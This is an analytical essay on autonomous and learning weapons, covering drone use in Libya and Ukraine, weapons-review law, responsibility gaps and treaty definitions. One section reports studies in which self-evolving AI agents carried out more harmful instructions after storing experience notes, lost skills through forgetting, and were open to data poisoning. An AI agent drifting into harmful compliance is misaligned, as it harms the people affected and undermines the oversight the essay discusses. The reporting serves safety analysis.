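In 2021 many news reports suggested that a drone with trained recognition had attacked people by itself for the first time. They were based on a passage in a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when drones pursued retreating troops and supply convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

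The passage did not show that a Kargu-2 had used this ability in Libya or had killed anyone. It mentioned remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons together, without specifying which had carried out any particular attack or whether an operator had chosen the targets. It also gave no evidence that the Kargu-2 learned in use.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) count the Kargu-2 among the most advanced loitering munitions able to find particular people by facial recognition. But they note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what these weapons can do and whether anyone has used their autonomous modes in combat.

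### Trained recognition in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides much better evidence. Both sides use small drones that pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. A trained program on the drone can then finish the flight without the pilot.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, studied this software in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Ukrainian developers had retrained publicly available AI models on data from the front and installed them on various drones. The drones could steer themselves over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to a summary in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

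Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She attributed the gain to drones no longer needing constant manual control or a stable radio link. The figures therefore do not measure how well the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

In early 2025 people still chose the targets. Bondar explains in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* that the recognition software helped operators identify objects and lock on to one. She told Scott Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

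Reporters saw the same pattern at a demonstration in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law and used by dozens of military units. Its neural network learned to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage. At a test site, the pilot flew the drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car on a screen and waited for a red flash showing that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

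The software can take over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, for example, that takes 18 seconds. The pilot may be able to watch and intervene then, but not if jamming has cut the link, which is when the software is most useful.

When used this way, the Lupynis is a trained weapon but not an autonomous one, because a person selects the individual target. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that this kind of technology can also choose a target autonomously.

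Another Ukrainian drone, the Bumblebee, comes from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It can recognise a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), which cites the Ukrainian brigade Khartiia. It is unclear from this whether crews let the drone choose targets by itself, since it could also fly without a pilot towards a target somebody has already selected.

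### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest public evidence that a trained weapon selected its own target and killed people comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukraine has documented these as the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system. Operators directed the drone en route, but LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed it had selected the target itself.

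Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition software they could still read. Investigators can learn from such software how the program works and perhaps which categories of object it looks for, but not exactly which pictures it would classify as a truck or a fuel tank, because that depends on the network's weights. If the weights also survived, investigators could run the network on pictures of the petrol station and see how it responded.

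This case is much better documented than the Kargu-2 case, with a date, a place, known victims and a wreck. But all the physical evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the wreck is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what happened in its last seconds. The published accounts do not indicate that the drone's software changed during the flight.

It is also unclear how common these drones are. The *New York Times* called the system experimental, but three days before the strike the Kyiv Post had reported AI-enabled Molniyas in mass use over the city (Zakharchenko, 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*). Both descriptions could be accurate if Russia was testing the system on a large scale.

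Trained guidance had been unreliable not long before. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 study by the Institute for the Study of War, reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both had trouble bringing machine learning to the front in 2024 and early 2025. They turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. In October 2026, NPR reported a warning by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI might lead battlefield decisions as early as the next year.

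### Learning between flights and learning in flight

Armies and manufacturers change what their drones recognise, in the known cases by having engineers retrain the network on the ground. Bondar reported that Ukrainian developers do this. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian companies with both civilian and security customers retrain their models "continuously". Neither account gives a timetable, so the typical age of a frontline drone's network is unknown.

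A fleet can therefore learn even though no individual drone does. Suppose that on Monday several drones dive at wooden copies of a rocket launcher. Engineers label the videos "decoy" and add them to the training data. By Friday they have a new network that ignores most wooden launchers, and they install it on every drone launched on Saturday.

Wiener described game-playing machines in much the same way. In his account, the machine stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and then resumes play with new weights.

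Official definitions can blur this difference. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which defines AI systems as varying in their "adaptiveness after deployment". That phrase can cover both a fleet that gets new software every month and a drone that changes its own neural network in flight.

No well-documented case exists of a weapon in combat retraining its recognition network during a mission. Armies keep such details secret, so some cases may exist, but there are practical reasons to expect few. Training needs correct answers, and a drone in the air has nobody to label its sensor data. An attack drone also destroys itself when it succeeds, so data from the impact can help train only other drones. Training also takes more computing power than recognition, and a small drone has little to spare.

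A less dramatic kind of change in flight is probably common. After a pilot has selected a vehicle, a tracking program has to find it again in every new frame of video. The vehicle looks larger as the drone approaches, and the angle and light may change. Many civilian tracking programs deal with this by storing a picture of the object, called a template, and mixing in the latest view:

new template = (1 − a) × old template + a × latest view.

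This has the same form as the moving threshold in the earlier example of a device that learns. If a is 0.1, only about 4% of the original picture remains after 30 frames, or roughly one second of video. The designers usually want this, but if smoke or a wall hides the vehicle for a second, the template can turn into a picture of the smoke or wall, which the program will then follow.

Manufacturers do not generally publish which tracking methods their weapons use. A drone that used this method would change part of its rule in flight, but only its description of a single object that a person had already chosen. That change could still send the drone to the wrong place. In combat footage published in January 2024 and described by the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A drifted template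 could have caused this, as could a fault in the recognition software or the controls.

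## Whether a weapon that changes can be predicted, tested and answered for

Nobody has documented a weapon that retrains its recognition network during a mission, so the debate about learning weapons is mostly hypothetical. Critics call such weapons unpredictable, but the word covers two separate problems, one of which mines have always had.

### Who will meet the weapon, and what it will do

A soldier who lays a mine knows that it will explode under anyone heavy enough, but not who will step on it. It could be an enemy next week or a farmer in forty years. The user of a learning weapon may not know who will encounter it either, and also cannot be sure how it will respond, because its response to the same person or vehicle may change after launch.

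A simple formula keeps the two problems apart. Take something that the weapon should not hit, such as a bus. Let m be the number of buses that a minefield or a fleet of drones will meet while it is active, and s the chance that it strikes a bus it meets. The expected number of buses hit is then roughly

m × s.

An anti-vehicle mine will almost certainly explode if a bus drives over it, and that chance stays the same over time. Almost all the doubt is about whether a bus will drive over it, which depends on where the road goes, whether refugees are moving and how long the mine lasts. For a drone with a frozen network, testers can estimate the chance that it would attack a bus it encounters by showing the network pictures of buses. For a drone that learns in flight, that chance might be 1% at launch and 20% an hour later.

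A fixed rule does not make a weapon's behavior fully predictable. The German T-5 torpedo steered by a simple rule, but American analysts failed to predict how it would respond to the clatter of towed pipes.

| Weapon | What will it meet? | What will it do then? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Unknown, possibly for decades | Explode, if the fuse still works |
| Ship-counting sea mine | Unknown | Wait or explode, depending on a count that its owner could work out |
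| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Whatever flies near the ship while the mode is on | Fire at objects that meet its three conditions |
| Drone with a frozen network | Unknown within its search area | Usually what it did in tests, with occasional surprises |
| Drone that learns in flight | Unknown within its search area | Depends on what it has met so far |

With a learning weapon, the problems of predicting its surroundings and predicting its behaviour also make each other worse. What the weapon has already encountered affects what it does next, so a commander who misjudges the traffic in an area may also misjudge how the weapon will behave. A pressure mine's trigger, by contrast, stays the same however many people walk past it.

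Learning does not automatically make a weapon more dangerous than a mine. A torpedo that learned for ten minutes in an empty stretch of ocean would endanger fewer civilians than a mine on a village path. The harder problem is that learning changes the weapon, which undermines the tests that armies rely on before they use it.

### What a weapons review has to foresee

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own rules. Two US Army officers explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that American reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently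 indiscriminate, and whether a specific ban covers it. Many countries do much less, and Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, describes general compliance with the duty to review as low.

The argument that a review cannot cover a learning weapon has three premises:

1. Reviewers have to foresee how the weapon will behave in normal use.
2. Their evidence comes from how it behaved up to the day of the review.
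3. A learning weapon's rule changes after that day.

It follows that the army will be using a weapon that nobody has reviewed.

Suppose testers show a drone 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles and it accepts none of them as targets. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. This assumes that the pictures are a fair sample of what the drone will meet in war, and that the drone will use the same rule in flight as in the test. Freezing the network guarantees only that the rule stays the same, and a drone that learns in use loses that guarantee.

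The first assumption is doubtful for any trained weapon. Kwik mentions an experiment in which image classifiers identified a picture of a tabby cat as an elephant after researchers laid a grey texture over it. In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, a drone passes a thorough review and then kills several civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one particular angle, causes a false recognition. The drone could make this mistake without learning anything in flight.

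Kwik also quotes an earlier warning that continued learning could make a review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". Kwik accepts that the underlying concern is valid but considers it often overstated, since changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter how a network behaves. This is a good answer if only a few weights change, but a weaker one if thousands of small changes push in the same direction. It is hard to say when gradual drift has become large enough to require another review.

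The ICRC draws a stronger conclusion. International law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon must be capable of being used lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, using it amounts to "blind firing".

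In the body of its paper, the ICRC concludes that weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun would "likely be indiscriminate by nature". The executive summary, which it added in a later version, uses the weaker "potentially". The sentence with "likely" directly follows a passage about swarms, whose collective behaviour is predictable only as a set of probabilities, so it is unclear whether the stronger wording applies to a single learning drone.

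Artillery crews know only roughly where a shell will land, so the objection to weapons that learn cannot be uncertainty alone. But the crews have measured the spread of earlier shots, and the next shell will follow much the same pattern. The ICRC's conclusion is convincing for a weapon whose learning could change its behaviour in almost any way, but less convincing if reviewers can limit what the weapon learns and check that the limits hold.

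### How much a system can change

There are no public test results for weapons that learn in use. The best recent evidence comes from agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites or controlling a simulated household robot.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents built on seven models. Each agent first completed harmless tasks, and the program stored short notes on how it had done so. Before each new task, the program added the three most relevant notes to the model's instructions. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions with and without the notes.

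The rate rose for every model on all three safety tests. GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of the harmful household instructions without notes and 29.0% with them. On one of the two web tests, its rate rose from 37% to 50%. Across all models and tests, the increases ranged from about 2 to 14 percentage points.

To check whether longer instructions had caused the change, the researchers replaced the notes with the same amount of text about the agent's general role. GPT-4o's rate on that web test was 38% with this text, compared with 51% with notes the agent had gathered as it worked. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe. When the agents kept adding notes during use, the rate rose early, and no model returned to its starting level.

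Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this to the content of the notes, which described how to finish a task but never when to refuse one. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harmful actions but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

These agents had frozen weights and only their memory grew, so the experiment supports the point that a trained system with a large enough memory can be as hard to predict as one that learns. The percentages do not apply to a drone, which has no instructions to refuse, and newer models may behave differently. But a weapon that stored only its successful attacks would have a similar gap in its memory, with no examples of when to hold fire.

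A system can also lose skills it once had, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports on agents that kept rewriting their own harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. The agents improved when they practised on a single set of programming tasks. But after practising on a second set, SWT-Bench, they could solve almost none of the tasks in the first, SWE-Bench. The results suggest that agents forget less when the tasks are more alike.

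A weapon that adapted to a desert and then to a town might lose abilities in the same way. If it lost the ability to recognise ambulances, its users might not find out until it encountered one.

Comparing a system before and after it has learned may not reveal such failures. In a case study in *SEAGym* (2026), an agent finished with a higher score than it started with, but one of the versions saved along the way had broken down and failed tasks that the agent solved both earlier and later. The researchers did not count this as ordinary forgetting, because the main cause was a change to the agent's own software that violated the rules for ordering messages. If an armed drone failed, it could endanger the people below it in either case.

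### Teaching a weapon the wrong lesson

A weapon that learns in combat learns partly from the enemy, and even a correct lesson can do damage. The earlier example of a program that recognised tanks by two features, a long barrel and mud, can illustrate this. After three pictures, its weights were 0.77 for the barrel and 0.09 for mud, and it accepted anything that scored above 0.6.

Suppose the program keeps learning in use. On a dry road it detects a wooden dummy tank, which scores 0.68, and then receives the correct label, "not a tank". The weight for the barrel drops by 0.68, from 0.77 to 0.09. The program converts the sum of the weights into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−sum), so a real tank on a dry road now scores 1 / (1 + e^−0.09), or 0.52, and a muddy one scores 0.54. Both scores are below 0.6, so the program ignores both tanks.

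The damage occurs because the program has no feature that distinguishes a wooden barrel from a steel one. A real network has far more features and usually changes its weights in smaller steps, so one dummy would not have this effect, though an enemy could put out hundreds.

Data poisoning is the deliberate use of misleading training data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses an attacker who knows the current state of the model and can corrupt the data for K out of T successive tasks. It includes a proof that, under certain assumptions about random errors in the data, a defence that checks tasks against one another lets the system keep converging if K grows more slowly than T. This condition fails if the attacker keeps corrupting a tenth of all tasks, but it could hold if they corrupt 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000, because the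 corrupted share falls from 10% to 1%.

An enemy is present throughout a war and could plausibly affect a constant share of what a weapon encounters. The guarantee also applies to the long run, while an attack drone may fly for less than an hour.

If a fleet of drones pooled its data, a decoy could mislead drones that had never been near it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the copying of stored experience from one agent to another as a separate safety problem.

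Freezing the network has a drawback too, because the enemy can keep using any trick that works. The T-5 torpedoes turned towards noisemakers until the end of the war. Kwik compares learning in use to an email filter that keeps adapting as spammers change their methods, and notes that a frozen model cannot adapt this way.

### Limits on what it may learn

France argued in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons would most likely have to learn by themselves, because nobody could realistically program every scenario of a military operation in advance. Taddeo and Blanchard quote this in their comparison of official definitions. If France is right, banning all learning would rule out some weapons that armies will want, so it matters whether limits could make learning safe enough to review.

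One design would combine two recognition programs. The first, F, is frozen, and reviewers have tested it. The second, G, learns in use. The weapon may strike only if both agree:

strike if F(x) = yes and G(x) = yes.

Whatever G learns, the weapon cannot strike something that F would reject. Reviewers can therefore treat F as the worst case for any single sensor reading, without predicting G.

The guarantee does not extend to a whole mission. Suppose a drone repeatedly meets vehicles in an area with 10 tanks and 100 buses, and F accepts 90% of the tanks and 1% of the buses. The drone will strike nine tanks for every bus, so 10% of strikes hit buses. Now suppose that G wrongly learns to reject nine out of ten of the tanks that F accepts, but none of the buses. The drone will then strike 0.9 tanks for every bus, so about 53% of strikes hit buses. F still accepts every target that is struck,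 but the drone passes over most of the tanks and keeps flying until it finds a target that G also accepts. A short time limit would reduce this danger by ending the search sooner.

The design also gives up much of what France wanted, because G can only make the weapon more selective. The weapon could not learn to recognise a new type of tank that F rejects.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that improve after deployment, proposes a more general version of the same idea, in which every update would have to stay within an "admissible region" of safe behaviour. It also finds that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of abilities that matter for safety. The bounded learning weapon is therefore a reasonable design in theory, but the robots that would provide the best evidence for it do not yet have the necessary safeguard.

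### Reviewing the weapon again

Another answer is to repeat the legal review. The ICRC holds that a state must review an autonomous weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Similarly, in American practice, the original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, according to the Lieber Institute article.

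The article describes a May 2025 exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors of an autonomous targeting system stopped recognising the tanks. Soldiers might need retrained software within hours, but a single office at the army's legal headquarters has to approve substantial changes. The article suggests letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, letting regional commands approve changes to a system that headquarters has already reviewed, and creating a faster process for urgent cases. It also recommends defining more precisely when retraining requires a new review.

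These proposals could work well for a fleet that engineers retrain between missions, because somebody can examine each version before launch. They are much less useful for a weapon that learns in flight. A drone that updated its network ten times a second would go through 36,000 versions in an hour, and a hundred drones learning separately would go through 3.6 million.

Reviewers could instead approve everything the weapon might learn before the next review, but to do that they would again need limits on its learning. Software could also test each new version on stored pictures of buses and ambulances, and restore the previous version if the new one failed. This should catch a sudden breakdown like the one in SEAGym, but it would not catch errors about anything missing from the stored pictures.

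Kwik instead proposes using repeated review to learn from failures that even careful armies do not foresee. An army that reports and studies the first failure can prevent the next. In the clothing example, several platoons in the same region have the same accident, and a prompt warning after the first could have saved the later victims. This approach works best when every drone has the same frozen network, because a failure in one reveals a fault in all. If each drone has learned separately, investigators may not know which others have the fault.

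### Could it spare more civilians than a mine?

Supporters of more capable weapons can point out that mines are a very low standard for comparison, because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian and a camera with a good recognition program often can.

Suppose 1,000 people cross a piece of ground, 100 of them soldiers. Pressure mines would hit both groups in proportion, so about 90% of the victims would be civilians. An automatic gun that fires at 90% of soldiers and 5% of civilians would hit 90 soldiers and 45 civilians, so a third of its victims would be civilians. If learning in use raised its error rate for civilians to 20%, it would hit 180 civilians, and they would make up two-thirds of its victims.

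Even after this drift, civilians would make up a smaller share of the gun's victims than of the mines'. But a more selective weapon can still do more harm in total if it can fire repeatedly. A mine explodes only once, so twenty mines would hit about 18 civilians, assuming one victim per mine. The gun could hit 180 if it had enough ammunition.

In this example, most of the advantage over mines comes from trained recognition, which a frozen weapon also has. Learning in use would help only if the weapon received reliable information about its mistakes. A gun has no obvious way to detect that the person it shot was a civilian, and it might even record the shot as a success.

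Being better than a mine is not enough to make a weapon lawful to use. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to choose another weapon if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm, for instance by letting a person intervene before the strike.

### The responsibility gap

Reviews and limits are meant to prevent wrongful deaths. When they fail, someone has to decide who is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would leave nobody to hold responsible. The argument runs as follows:

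1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has this control as long as the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither of them can adequately predict or control what it does.
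4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for the machine's mistakes.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A mathematician might have proved that the lift's average performance would become optimal, but no one could have predicted from the proof that this person would be stuck that day.

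Matthias's third premise is true of a particular mistake but less convincing about mistakes in general. He stresses that a machine that learns by trial and error is certain to make errors, because it needs them to learn. Anyone who knows this and installs a lift that learns this way has accepted that it will sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. When the machine is a weapon, knowing that it will make errors is a strong reason not to launch it near civilians.

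Three years later, *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to war. Its hypothetical example is an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation correctly and has its own reasons for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

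Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it acted on what it had learned since leaving them, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
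4. The machine is not responsible either, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unreliable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The imagined aircraft is different because it has something like beliefs, desires and values that it can revise. A drone that adjusts its weights in flight has nothing comparable, so if it attacks a bus by mistake, the error is much more like a stray shell than a pilot's disobedience.

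*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally objectionable in principle. One reason to reject the argument is that it seems to require a machine with enough agency to relieve its commander of responsibility but too little to bear any itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are in this position. They make their own choices, so their commander does not fully control them, but they are too young to be responsible for what they do.

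The example shows that such an in-between position is possible, but it also weakens Sparrow's conclusion. If a child soldier kills a civilian, few people would think it unfair to blame the commander who sent the child to fight.

### A mine that kills decades later

If the responsibility gap comes from learning, it should not arise with mines. Suppose a farmer in Cambodia steps on a mine that a soldier laid forty years ago. By Matthias's criteria, nobody has lost control of the machine, because it works as its makers specified. The soldier did not know who the victim would be, but knew that the mine would explode under anyone and might stay in the ground for years. Responsibility therefore falls on the soldier and the commanders who ordered the minefield.

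In practice there may be nobody left to hold responsible. The soldier may be dead, the army may no longer exist, and the maps may have been lost or never drawn. Time and poor records cause this gap, and better records could narrow it.

Sparrow reaches a different conclusion, that antipersonnel mines violate the same condition as autonomous weapons. When an army uses mines, he argues, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who will be killed, and which civilians die is an accident.

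This is a serious criticism of mines, but it changes the test from whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a death to whether anyone chose the victim. The people who laid a mine can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Nobody chooses the victim of a stray artillery shell either, so it would also fail the new test. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later argument of Sparrow's about respect for enemy soldiers, makes the related objection that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

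Learning makes it harder to establish what went wrong. Investigators can rerun a network whose weights were fixed before deployment on pictures of the scene, but if the weapon kept learning, they need the weights it had at the moment of the strike, which the explosion may have destroyed. Without those weights, they may be unable to tell whether the fault came from the original training, the commander's choice of area or an enemy's decoys. A flight recorder that transmitted each update could help, unless jamming cut the link.

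### Holding the person who deploys it responsible

The most direct reply to both philosophers is to base responsibility on the decision to activate the weapon rather than on control over the strike. A commander may have no control over what a learning weapon does after an hour of flight but has full control over whether to launch it. Similarly, someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bites, even though they didn't choose which child it would attack.

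The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. In its view, if a commander activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. The same reasoning applies to mines, and the ICRC points out that a 1996 agreement on mines already applies several of the rules for attacks from the moment someone lays one.

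Military practice offers some support for holding commanders responsible. Australian doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists a commander's three attributes as responsibility, authority and accountability. Many Western armies also expect subordinates to act on their own initiative within the commander's stated aims, so commanders are used to being responsible for actions they did not direct in detail. However, a human subordinate who commits a crime can share the blame, while the blame for a drone's actions falls entirely on people who were not there.

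Sparrow's concern about fairness therefore still matters. A lieutenant who is given a reassuring manual and ordered to launch a learning drone may know less about the danger than anyone else involved. The officials who approved the weapon and the company that described its limits should bear more responsibility than the lieutenant.

According to Kwik, if a weapon's fault kills people even though reviewers tested it thoroughly and its users had no warning, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody is to blame. That defence gets weaker after the first incident, because an army that knows about a fault should take every feasible step to prevent a repeat. It is also weaker from the start for a weapon with no limits on its learning, because its users chose it for its ability to change and cannot easily claim to be surprised when it does.

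Convicting an individual is usually harder than showing that an army took a bad risk, because a court generally has to establish what the accused knew or intended. A state can still compensate the victims without a conviction, as the United States did after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In that case, though, investigators could at least establish what the crew had seen and who had given the order to fire.

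## How definitions and treaties treat mines and learning weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only the weapons that met its definition. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include landmines. Other governments have preferred much narrower definitions, which exclude mines and almost every other weapon in service.

### What each definition covers

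Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions from governments, NATO and the ICRC. Only those of China and France mention learning.

China's 2018 position paper lists five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. The first four are that the weapon carries enough force to kill, that no human intervenes at any stage of its task, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it kills regardless of the circumstances or the target. The fifth, "evolution", is that the weapon learns from its surroundings and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

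A buried antipersonnel mine has the first four features and falls outside the definition only because it does not learn. A Phalanx gun and a learning drone with a working off switch also fall outside it, because an operator can stop them. The definition covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, which are already illegal. China has supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but under this definition a ban would require it to give up almost nothing. The Chinese military's 2011 definition was much wider. It covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, which would include drones with trained recognition.

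France wrote in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but that they would be able to move, have no link of any kind to the chain of command, and "most likely" learn by themselves. France therefore expected these weapons to learn but did not make learning a strict requirement. The lack of a link to the chain of command matters more, because a government could take a weapon out of the definition by fitting it with a radio.

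Britain's definition of an autonomous system used to require that it be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The document containing that definition also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, although Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of Britain's allies. The campaign group Article 36 warned that British statements of this kind "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". According to Lundgren and Wood, Britain has since adopted softer wording, but its definition is still narrower than the American one.

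In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought machines were very unlikely ever to understand intent. Language models can now act on loosely worded instructions, so the old British definition might cover more systems today than when it was written, depending on what "understanding" means.

The Dutch definition of 2017 comes closest to describing a minefield. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching "predefined criteria", after a human has deployed it knowing that nobody can stop the attack. A learning weapon might fall outside this definition, because once it has revised its target profile, its criteria are no longer the ones people set beforehand.

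A mine meets the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the section on scope exempts mines by name, along with unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance. The exemption is probably there because the Pentagon has a separate policy for mines. It does not imply that a person chooses the mine's target.

The last two columns of this table assume that the drone has no contact with its operators:

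| Definition | Pressure mine | Phalanx in automatic mode | Drone with a frozen network | Drone that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US directive | Exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| France, 2016 | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | Only if it kills regardless of target |
| Britain's former definition | No | No | No | Only if it understands intent |

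### Whether a definition should mention learning

Taddeo and Blanchard want definitions to include adaptability, a system's ability to change its own rules. They see it as the main source of the problems with prediction, control and responsibility, and think a definition that omits it would hide those problems. They criticise the American and ICRC definitions for omitting it, although they consider them the most comprehensive.

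Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They point out that armies are replacing hand-written rules with AI, for example to recognise targets automatically. But makers normally stop such programs from learning before they are used. The shift to AI is therefore a good reason for a definition to mention training, but a much weaker reason for it to mention change during use.

Lundgren and Wood object that a definition of autonomous weapons should leave open whether such weapons are lawful and whether they exist yet, because people want to use the definition to debate those questions. They think a definition that requires learning is not neutral about legality, since an army almost certainly could not adequately test a weapon that learns. On their view, such a definition would make all autonomous weapons illegal without anyone having to examine an actual weapon.

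The objection depends on the claim that no learning weapon could pass a review, which is uncertain if designers can limit what the weapon learns. It also does not apply to Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition, in which learning is optional. Lundgren and Wood make a stronger point about Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons. They write that these criticisms rely on the definition but assume that the weapons keep learning in use, which the definition does not require.

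Narrow definitions can also be biased, but toward permitting weapons rather than banning them. China's and Britain's let governments condemn autonomous weapons while keeping the ones they had.

Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which lawmakers can add terms. It covers landmines and other machine-based weapons that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without further human input. The condition about working properly keeps weapons regulated even when they are broken. "Machine-based" excludes animals but allows for machines with living parts, so Skinner's pigeon-guided bomb might count, but a dog carrying a mine would not.

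The added terms would specify, for example, the type of target and whether the weapon can modify its own programming. Lundgren and Wood think weapons that learn in use would probably be illegal and worth banning in advance, and they want a refined definition that identifies them. Like Taddeo and Blanchard, they want lawmakers to state whether a weapon can change its own rules. In practice, the two pairs differ mainly on where to put that statement.

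The choice of definition still affects which weapons a treaty would leave unregulated. A definition that requires learning would exclude mines, though they have treaties of their own. It would also exclude the Harpy and every drone with a frozen network, including the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia if its software did not change in flight. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the treaty by freezing the network's weights.

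A broad definition with no separate rule on learning covers every weapon, but the same rules must then suit both a ship's gun and a drone that revises its target profile over a town. Rules strict enough for the drone might ban the ship's gun. Governments would probably respond by weakening the rules or adding exemptions, like the Pentagon's exemption for mines.

A broad definition with an extra rule for learning weapons avoids both problems, but lawyers would then have to define learning, which would be difficult in some cases. For example, a tracking program that updates its picture of a vehicle changes part of its rule in flight, although few governments would want to ban it.

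### How the law dealt with mines

Governments began to regulate mines long before anyone called them autonomous. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines was a response to the drifting mines of the Russo-Japanese War. It requires mines and torpedoes to be designed to become harmless once the people who use them lose control of them. An unanchored contact mine must do so within an hour, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses.

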